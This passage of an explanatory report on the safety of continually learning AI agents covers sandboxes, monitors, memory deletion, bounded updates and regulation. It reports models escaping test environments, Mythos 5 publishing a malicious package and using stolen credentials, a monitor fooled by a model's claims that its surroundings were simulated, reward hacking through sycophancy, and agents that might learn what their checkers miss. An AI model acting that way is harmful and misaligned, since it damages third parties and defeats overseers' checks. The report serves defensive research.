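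The researchers therefore saved the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested each saved version on the same 40 requests, without letting the agent store anything from the test. They counted a failure only if the agent responded safely to the same request without memory. In simulations of a medical practice and a university office, the failure rate generally rose as memories accumulated. It reached roughly 30% to 50% with designs that searched widely through old memories, but stayed around 10% to 20% with one that favoured recent events. These rates overstate the everyday risk because the researchers had picked requests that caused trouble in a pilot run. With randomly chosen requests, the failure rate was lower but still rose.

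Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that examines what the agent has retrieved and predicts whether its response will be unsafe. It caught 97% of the failures in the medical simulation and 98% in the university one, but roughly half of its alarms were false, judging by the published scores. The monitor predicts only the next response, which is much easier than forecasting behaviour 20 sessions ahead.

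Zhao and colleagues measured safety every 20 steps as their agents learned from harmless household tasks. Unsafe behaviour rose early and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. In runs of more than 800 steps, however, safety kept declining, which a sandbox test that ended when the curve flattened would have missed.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents' reliability through 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. Accuracy generally fell, even though the weights never changed. Replacing the model that maintained an agent's memory could also make the agent lose facts it had kept. A company that upgrades the model behind a long-running agent should test the new model with the agent's existing memory, since testing the model alone wouldn't reveal this loss.

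There is less evidence about weight updates. Shao and colleagues reran Absolute Zero with a safety test every ten steps, but they tracked a single training run, not a set of diverging copies. Outside language agents, *ContinualDrive* (2026) compares a self-driving system after each update with the version that was deployed. It repeats the training with different random seeds, which helps separate the effect of the order of lessons from chance.

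Forecasting the effect of a weight update is still imprecise. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to predict unintended behaviour from the training data before training begins. In one test, it predicted that a behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, but the actual rate after training was 63.4%. Simpler methods based on keywords or meaning had predicted 0%. The forecast took between a tenth and about a quarter of the computing time that training took. That makes it useful as a warning, but a developer who would accept a 25% rate and reject a 60% rate would have wrongly accepted this update.

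None of these trials trained a monitor on sandbox histories and then used it to forecast where deployed copies were heading.

### Small differences and the weather

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two ways the proposal could fail. One is that small differences between copies might grow quickly, a sensitivity that mathematicians call chaos. Meteorologists, for example, understand the physics of the atmosphere well, but they can't measure every gust of wind, and their measurement errors grow until a forecast for a particular day next month is nearly useless.

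Learning agents could have the same problem. Suppose one copy of the accounting agent saves a note that another copy doesn't. The note changes how the first copy handles the next invoice, which changes the feedback it gets and what it learns next. If the copies' behaviour differs by 0.1% at first and the difference doubles every ten sessions, it will reach about 100% after 100 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only about 33 sessions.

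Nobody knows whether learning agents are this sensitive. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the order of past interactions, the failure rate still rose in several designs, though the effect was much smaller in one. This suggests that overall risk depends more on what an agent has stored than on the order it arrived in. But the average failure rate over many requests can be stable even when individual copies of an agent are unpredictable.

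Chaos would therefore undermine monitors more than sandboxes. A meteorologist who can't name next March's rainy days can still estimate how many there will be. Similarly, a sandbox might show that 3% of copies will go wrong, but not which ones. That would help a developer decide whether to release the system, though it wouldn't help a customer decide whether to trust a particular copy.

### Rare but stable end states

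The other obstacle is that a learning system may have several stable end states, called attractors. An agent that follows a note and records a success has more reason to follow the note next time. One copy might settle into asking Priya before every payment, and another into never asking. If all the sandbox copies settled into the cautious habit, the evaluators might never discover the other one.

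Suppose 1 history in 10,000 leads to a bad end state. The chance that none of 1,000 independent test runs reaches that state is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. If the developer then releases a million copies, about 100 will reach it. The developer would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If none of 1,000 runs reaches a bad end state, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 3,000 of the million copies would end up in a bad state.

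This calculation assumes that the sandbox histories resemble real ones. An attacker would deliberately look for the 1 history in 10,000, and the copy might stay in the bad state long after the attack ended. Evaluators can also search deliberately, and should find some bad states much sooner than they would by random testing. But no number of failed searches can prove that there are no bad states. Chaos cannot be ruled out this way either, although a single pair of diverging copies is enough to demonstrate it.

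A curious agent, meaning one rewarded for novelty, is more sensitive to small differences, so its path is harder to forecast. But it also reaches states that a less curious agent would never visit, so a sandbox is more likely to reveal them. An agent that avoids surprise is steadier but may get stuck in a bad state. Evaluators could make sandbox copies more curious than the released version, which would help them find out which states are possible, but not how often the released version would reach them.

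Developers could also choose learning methods that are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour contractive update rules, under which early differences between copies of a system fade when the copies have the same experiences. They also suggest limiting how much experience a system accumulates and adding mechanisms that pause or undo learning.

### Would existing methods be enough?

Pacchiardi and colleagues also address the objection that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple end states. They reply that only experiments can settle this, which is a reason to start testing current systems. That seems right, and even a discouraging result would show developers which learning methods to avoid.

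Another objection is that nobody can fully test language agents now, because users keep building new ones around the same model. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree, but see this as more reason to study how such agents change. A further objection is that developers already fine-tune models and try to provoke bad behaviour before release, to see what a model might become. The reply is that these tests don't cover what a particular copy experiences later, which a monitor could use.

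Researchers who study systems that learn a series of narrow tasks can run a full set of tests after each one. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that general-purpose systems have too many tasks and too many separate copies to be tested this way. This argument is less convincing for systems like Cursor's, where every user gets the same tested update.

The remaining objection is that filters on a system's outputs are enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that filters may miss new abilities and tendencies, or detect them too late. Evidence from Anthropic partly supports both sides. In September 2026 the company published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The filters that normally block cyberattacks were off, but Anthropic found that they would have stopped the three incidents it studied closely. In the most serious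 case, a separate monitor that also read the model's reasoning flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Filters can evidently catch some plainly dangerous actions whatever the model believes, but an agent that has learned to pay invoices without approval might do nothing that a filter would flag as dangerous.

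### Do sandboxes hold?

The same incidents raise doubts about sandboxes. Each model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. Anthropic didn't discover the earliest incident, from January 2026, until August.

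Even a correctly configured sandbox might not have contained every model. Earlier in July, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown security flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Making a test realistic can also conflict with containing the model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the internet. A sandbox for learning agents might have to run for months, and the copies inside could learn about its weaknesses as they worked.

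An agent may behave differently in a sandbox than in real use. Anthropic built a simulation of the most serious incident, and Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had written that something about the situation was fake, so these rates may overstate how often the models would act this way if they believed the consequences were real. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 wrongly believed, or at least wrote, that a real environment was simulated. When Anthropic replayed the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, so sandbox results could overstate or understate the risk.

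Learning would make this harder to correct. Anthropic suspects that models tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations. A copy that spent 100 sessions in a sandbox could learn the same assumption, and might then take risks that a copy working for real clients would not. Evaluators should discard the sandbox copies afterwards, but forecasts based on those copies would still be distorted.

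Anthropic's tests before release had also failed to reveal how severe the problem was. The company had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The models' weights weren't changing during these incidents, so continual learning didn't cause this gap. Pausing a learning agent every ten sessions to repeat the same tests would leave the same gap each time.

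## Control over what an agent may learn

Tests before release can't reveal every way a learning agent might change, so developers also need some control over its learning. They can restrict what the agent stores, require approval for certain lessons, keep its updates close to the tested version, and remove lessons that turn out badly. How well these controls work depends on what kind of updates the agent makes.

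### Four properties of an update

An update is legible if people can read what changed and tell roughly what it will do. A note that Harlow's invoices arrive on the 3rd of the month is legible, but a night of training that slightly shifts a billion weights isn't, even if the developer keeps a list of every change. A Cartridge falls in between, because nobody can read its keys and values but people can read the text it was made from.

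An update is bounded if it can't move the system beyond a set distance from the version the developer tested. For example, training that keeps every weight within 1% of its released value is bounded. Without such a limit, an agent that trains every night can end up far from the tested version, even if each night's change is small. A size limit on a notes file is a weak bound, since a single line such as "never ask Priya before paying" can greatly change how the agent behaves.

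An update is reversible if people can undo both the update and its effect on later behaviour. Deleting a note the agent wrote a minute ago can undo both. Restoring last month's weights also removes a bad update, but it removes any good updates made since then too. Neither method recovers money the agent has already paid out.

An update can change many users' copies of an agent or only one. Cursor sends the same update to everyone, so it has only one version to test, but a mistake reaches every customer. A false note in the memory of one firm's agent harms only that firm, but the developer can't test every firm's memory.

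All four are matters of degree, and an update can have one without the others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks are much more severe when updates are unbounded and people can't read them, and that sharing unreadable memories among many copies adds another.

### One update from proposal to withdrawal

Suppose the accounting agent has asked Priya to approve 24 invoices from Harlow since January. She approved 23 and rejected one, which was a duplicate. The agent now proposes to stop asking. The steps below show how a controlled process might handle this proposal. Chen and colleagues discuss checks for most of them in their survey.

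1. **Proposal.** The agent drafts a rule, "Pay Harlow's invoices without asking Priya", and puts it in a holding area. It can't act on anything there.
2. **Evidence.** The agent attaches all 24 decisions, including the rejection. An agent that keeps only its successes may throw away the refusals and corrections that show where a lesson stops applying.
3. **Approval.** The finance director first decides whether the rule is permissible, and only then whether it is useful. She limits the rule to invoices under $500, paid to Harlow's existing bank account, until the end of September.
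4. **Trial.** Two copies of the agent, one with the rule and one without, process the same test invoices. The copy with the rule pays a duplicate, so the director adds a check for duplicates.
5. **Commitment.** The scaffold saves the old version of the memory, then stores the rule with its source, limits, approver and expiry date.
6. **Monitoring.** The firm repeats the tests after later updates, because a new lesson could change how the agent applies this one.
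7. **Withdrawal.** In August Harlow changes owners. The firm suspends the rule, finds everything the agent built on it, and removes or rebuilds those items. It tests the agent straight away, and again after the agent has gone on learning for a few weeks, in case the rule has come back.

Some evidence supports storing permissions with a lesson. In AuthMem-Bench, one of the tests in the survey, agents took unauthorised actions in 16.9% of cases. The rate fell to 0% when a structured label recorded what each memory entitled the agent to do, and the agents completed as many authorised tasks as before. Stating the source in ordinary prose helped less. Another study in the survey tested a check that rejects a lesson if all its evidence comes from one group of related sources. The check blocked all 25 planted lessons in the test, but an attacker could get around it by posing as several unrelated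 contributors.

The main drawback of the process is the time it takes people. If an agent proposed 40 lessons a day and each took three minutes to review, someone would spend two hours a day on them, and would probably soon start approving them unread. A firm could require approval only for lessons about money, permissions or personal data. Something other than the agent should then sort the lessons, because the agent could otherwise exempt its own from review.

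### Why deleting a lesson may not remove it

By August the agent may have noted in a summary that small regular suppliers don't need approval, and written a script that pays Harlow on the 5th of each month. Deleting the original rule doesn't change the summary or the script.

Agents produce a lot of this derived material. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test in which a language model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversational turns. The model can also draw on its earlier memories when it writes new ones. Storage software leaves more copies. Deleted rows can remain in a database file, backups keep deleted data, and version 2.2.1 of the memory system Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into its history table.

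In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can still reveal something after its user deletes it. They put an invented secret code into an agent's memory, copied it into a summary along with other records, and deleted the original record. When asked for the code, the model gave it correctly in about two thirds of cases. It never did so with a matching memory that had never contained the code. The summary repeated the records word for word, which made the code easy to copy. But in another test, no complete copy survived, only the code's parts in separate records and a public rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

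Recovery fell to zero when Saleh and colleagues also removed every summary that had drawn on the deleted record and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records. A filter that stopped the agent from saving the code again couldn't remove the copy the agent already had.

*MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general procedure for such repairs. The system keeps a graph that links each stored item to everything the agent made from it. When someone deletes or corrects an item, the system first withdraws everything derived from it, so the agent can't use it during the repair. The system then tries to rebuild the withdrawn items from material that is still valid. A rebuilt item goes back into use only if it passes a test and the rebuilt items it depends on have passed too.

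Rebuilding takes computing time, so the system chooses the set of items that maximises

total value of the rebuilt items − λ × total cost of rebuilding them

where λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 1, the agent's summary is worth 3 and costs 5 to rebuild, and the payment script is worth 6 and costs 2. The summary isn't worth rebuilding by itself. But if the script depends on it, rebuilding both gives 9 − 7 = 2, so the system rebuilds both.

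Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design as long as the graph is complete. However, the agent lost much of its memory. After deletions in ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, MemoRepair restored only 22.4% of the potentially repairable items. Attempting every possible repair would have restored 24.6%, so most of the loss came from the difficulty of rebuilding items rather than from skipping repairs to save computation.

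A repair has to follow the links in the graph, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that a system destroys those links when it condenses its records into loose summaries. A developer who wants to be able to withdraw lessons later has to record where each lesson came from when the agent learns it.

In an October 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues compared 12 groups of safety evaluations and found little evidence on this kind of repair. All 12 tested, at least in part, whether stored material later influences an agent. A few partially tested whether a system could be rolled back or a deletion verified, but none did so directly, and none tested whether a user could challenge what an agent had stored.

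They argue that this imbalance exists because a researcher can demonstrate an attack by finding one path that works, but has to check every place where the lesson might resurface to demonstrate a recovery. Most evaluations also stop once the agent has done harm or been blocked, so they measure whether a defence stopped one event, but not whether the lesson behind it is still in memory. The comparison covers selected studies and doesn't show how often real systems fail. AfterDeleteBench and MemoRepair, which it doesn't include, test part of what is missing, but both rely on a complete record of what each item was derived from.

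### Memory that people can read and edit

Most of this process is much easier if the agent keeps its lessons as text, because people can read a proposed rule, narrow it, and see which later notes repeat it. Readable memory also helps filters detect an attacker who teaches the agent a dangerous subject one harmless-looking piece at a time, which is harder to catch than a whole set of training examples submitted together. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that when lessons are text, a filter can check what the agent has retained as well as what it has seen.

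Notes also become harder to review as they accumulate. A manager can check 30 notes in a few minutes, but with 3,000 she would need another model to find the ones that matter, and she would have to trust its selection.

### Keeping learned strategies in the prompt

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a flaw in its reward without leaving a readable trace. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) suggest using the same rewards to change the model's instructions instead of its weights. They used GEPA, described earlier, in which a model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. A trick that earns reward should then appear in the prompt in plain English, where someone can delete it.

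They tried this with three deliberately flawed rewards. The model earned the first for following hints towards wrong answers in a multiple-choice test, and the second for expressing confidence in its own work. It earned the third for agreeing with simulated users who held strange beliefs, such as that their bathroom tiles were tracking them, but only when a user's history showed that they followed AI advice without checking it.

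In that third case, the resulting prompt told the model to look through the user's history, correct sceptical users and confirm the beliefs of trusting ones. Models trained by reinforcement learning exploited the rewards about as often, but mentioned this less consistently in their reasoning. When Biddulph and Carroll had another model delete the bad instructions, the score on the flawed reward fell and the score for the behaviour they wanted generally rose. The edited prompt for the third case told the model to say there was no scientific evidence and to recommend professional help.

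*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* also reports that in two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, although showing the prompt-writer examples from a model trained that way narrowed the gap. Deleting the main description of a trick sometimes left other instructions that still triggered it. For example, an instruction to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance" still led the model to endorse users' beliefs. If a model already exploits a flaw without being told to, the prompt may never mention the exploit.

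GEPA can also erase a learning agent's old lessons as it rewrites the prompt, as the earlier comparison of methods showed. The method seems most useful for finding out what a reward teaches before anyone uses that reward to change an agent's weights.

### Limits on distance from the tested version

A developer who can't read an update can still limit how much it changes the agent. The experiments on forgetting showed that distance between weights is a poor measure of this change, so the developer might instead measure the KL divergence between the updated agent's choices and those of the tested version. If the total divergence over a task passed a limit, the tested version could take over.

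Suppose the limit on total divergence from the tested version is 10. If the updated agent has a chattier style that adds about 0.005 per word, it reaches the limit after 2,000 harmless words. Suppose instead that the tested version would pay an unapproved invoice 2% of the time and the updated one would do so 90% of the time. The divergence on that decision is about 3.2, so the agent could make three such decisions and stay within the limit.

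A limit like this therefore controls how much the agent differs from its tested version, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. Developers could give more weight to differences in risky decisions, but they would have to know which decisions are risky. A tight limit also prevents useful learning, since an agent that has learned a lot ought to behave differently than it did when tested.

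### Updates with a proof

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, go further and prove that no update can undo certain safe behaviour. Their method is for small reinforcement learning agents, such as one that crosses a frozen lake on a grid without falling into a hole. The agent has learned one layout and must now learn another.

The method has three stages. First, a rule marks which actions are unsafe in which situations, such as stepping towards an adjacent hole. The method uses this rule to list every situation with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions available there.

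Second, it looks for the largest box around the current weights in which the agent stays safe. The box gives each weight θᵢ a range from θᵢ − αᵢ to θᵢ + αᵢ, and the method maximises Σ log αᵢ, which is equivalent to maximising the volume of the box. To check a box, it calculates the range of outputs the network could produce with any weights inside it. In a situation with m safe actions, the agent is certain to favour a safe one if

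total probability of the safe actions > m/(1 + m)

This works because the m safe actions then have an average probability above 1/(1 + m), while the unsafe actions have a total probability below that. At least one safe action must therefore be more probable than every unsafe one. With three safe actions out of four, the safe actions need a combined probability above 75%.

Third, the agent trains on the new layout with any method that adjusts the weights step by step. After each step, the method moves any weight that has left the box back to the box's edge. If a weight's range is 0.47 to 0.53 and training pushes it to 0.58, the method sets it to 0.53.

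The proof needs four assumptions:

- There are finitely many situations and actions, and the method can list all the dangerous ones.
- Every dangerous situation has at least one safe action.
- The agent is already safe, by the margin above, before it starts to adapt.
- In use, the agent always takes its most probable action instead of choosing at random.

The proof also assumes that the rule marking unsafe actions is correct. Under these conditions, the agent stays safe on the first layout at every step of training. The proof doesn't cover safety on the new layout, and the box may not contain a good solution to the new task.

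In the experiments, agents given ordinary training on a second lake still acted safely in 88% of the first lake's dangerous situations, but only 10% of their journeys across the first lake were free of unsafe moves. Elastic weight consolidation raised these figures to 94% and 60%, and SafeAdapt raised both to 100%. All three methods solved the new lake, though SafeAdapt did slightly worse than the others at the new task on the largest grid, which was eight squares by eight.

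Anisimov and colleagues don't claim that their method works for language models, and its assumptions would make it hard to extend to them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, so nobody could list the dangerous ones. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, and the calculated output ranges get looser in deeper networks, which shrinks the box. The method might suit a small component of an agent, such as a network that uses a few facts about an invoice to choose between paying, asking and waiting.

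### Stopping the learning automatically

A simpler safeguard is to pause learning when something looks wrong. The scaffold could run fixed tests after each update and stop further updates if the agent pays an invoice it should have asked about. A developer could also hold back each update until a monitor approves the behaviour it came from, so the agent never learns from a rejected action. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, such updates are reversible, and there is no strong reason to think they would make an agent less capable.

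The main drawback of pausing learning after a failed test is false alarms. If an agent takes 100 tests a day and each has a 1% chance of failing by accident, learning will stop on 63% of days. Requiring two failures in a row would prevent most false alarms, but a bad lesson would affect the agent for longer. A pause also doesn't remove what the agent has already learned, so someone still has to find and withdraw the bad lesson.

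Learning may also make one model's checks on another less reliable, since the agent being checked can learn what its checker misses, and shared memories could help the two collude.

### Will competitors accept less control?

All these controls take time, use computing or reduce performance, so a company that adopts them could lose customers to one that doesn't. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that, once continual learning is widespread, someone will release open-source agents with unbounded updates. If those agents were much more capable, companies that had preferred bounded and legible updates would be under pressure to allow unbounded ones too.

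The strength of this pressure depends on the size of the gap. According to the post, readable memory could plausibly be good enough for most office work, in which case few customers would have a reason to switch. Some controls are also attractive in themselves. A firm that lets an agent pay its bills will want to know who approved a rule and how to cancel it, and text notes are easier to debug.

The competitive pressure would be strongest in work such as mathematics or cancer research, if that work needs unrestricted weight updates. The post suggests that companies might then keep the freely learning agent for themselves and a few trusted partners, and regularly release tested, fixed copies to everyone else. That would protect the public from untested updates, but it would leave the least controlled agents inside the companies that build the most capable models. Competition is therefore most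 likely to weaken limits on weight updates, which are also the hardest controls for a customer to check.

### Approving changes in advance: medical devices

Regulators of medical devices already have a way to approve some learning before it happens. A manufacturer normally needs a new review from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. A 2022 law created an exception for changes described in a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can later make those changes without another submission.

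The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer should also state whether the changes will be automatic, and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals.

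One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects at least as many real emergencies. If the original detects 90% of them, the manufacturer could release a version with fewer false alarms that detects 91% without a new review, but not one that detects 88%. The manufacturer would also need a new review to sell the software for predicting emergencies 15 minutes ahead, even if it found that the software could do this, because the plan covered only false alarms.

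### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that continues to learn, the article exempts changes that the provider had already determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

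Article 15(4) addresses the risk that the biased outputs of a system that continues to learn will influence its later inputs. Suppose a hiring system rejects everyone from a certain college. It gets no data on how they would have performed, and if it learns from the people the company hired, it will predict with more confidence that the college's graduates would be bad employees. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and mitigate any such feedback loops that remain.

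Most of the Act's rules for high-risk AI were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A company relying on these rules should check which date applies to it. The rules don't cover many language agents. They usually cover an agent that ranks job applicants, for example, but not one that pays invoices.

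The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that most language agents use, have applied since August 2025. If a company modifies someone else's model enough, it takes on a provider's duties for the modification. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. When a developer keeps training its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, and the developer's duties continue.

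That threshold would almost never apply to an agent that learns on the job. Suppose a customer's agent runs on a 100-billion-parameter model that took 10²⁵ calculations to train, and the agent learns from a million tokens every night. Each night's training takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ calculations, so even if regulators added all the nights together, the agent would need about 15,000 years to reach the threshold. An agent that learns only by writing notes uses no training computation.

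### Can anyone approve lessons that the agent will choose?

The computing threshold reflects a wider assumption that a model's abilities depend mainly on its training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that this is becoming less true. They describe how a system can gain abilities without a better underlying model by using more computation for each answer, using better tools and scaffolding, or getting access to restricted assets such as confidential data. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have.

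They discuss continual learning separately and say it could further weaken rules based on testing a model before release. They suggest monitoring after release as a remedy, although they say much will depend on how continual learning works in practice. By their definition, it normally involves changes to a model's weights, but an agent that writes its own notes and scripts can also gain abilities in the other ways they describe. If the agent works in a laboratory with confidential data that its developer has never seen, the developer can't list in advance what it will learn there.

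Plans like the FDA's are very hard to write for an agent that chooses its own subjects, and perhaps its own methods. The intensive-care software has one job, a known kind of data and an agreed measure of success, so its manufacturer can describe a future change precisely. A plan for a self-initiated learner would have to be broader than a list of permitted lessons, which would prevent most of the learning that makes the agent worth having, but narrower than "whatever improves performance", which would not limit what the agent learns.

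A regulator or customer could instead approve the limits and the procedure. Goemans and colleagues describe a comparable change in model testing, where developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of trying to find the limit of its abilities. For a learning agent, the question could be what it might become after 100 sessions in a certain kind of job. The plan would then list which kinds of lesson the agent may adopt by itself, which need approval, what tests it must keep passing, and what happens when it fails one.

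A plan might let the accounting agent learn suppliers' invoice formats freely, require approval for any rule about payments, and prohibit lessons that change who can approve payments. That could work fairly well for notes, because a reviewer can see what each one is about. It would work much less well for weight updates, since training on invoice formats could also change how readily the agent asks for approval. A plan for weight updates would have to rely on testing the agent's behaviour after each one, with a saved copy of the old weights in case the agent failed.
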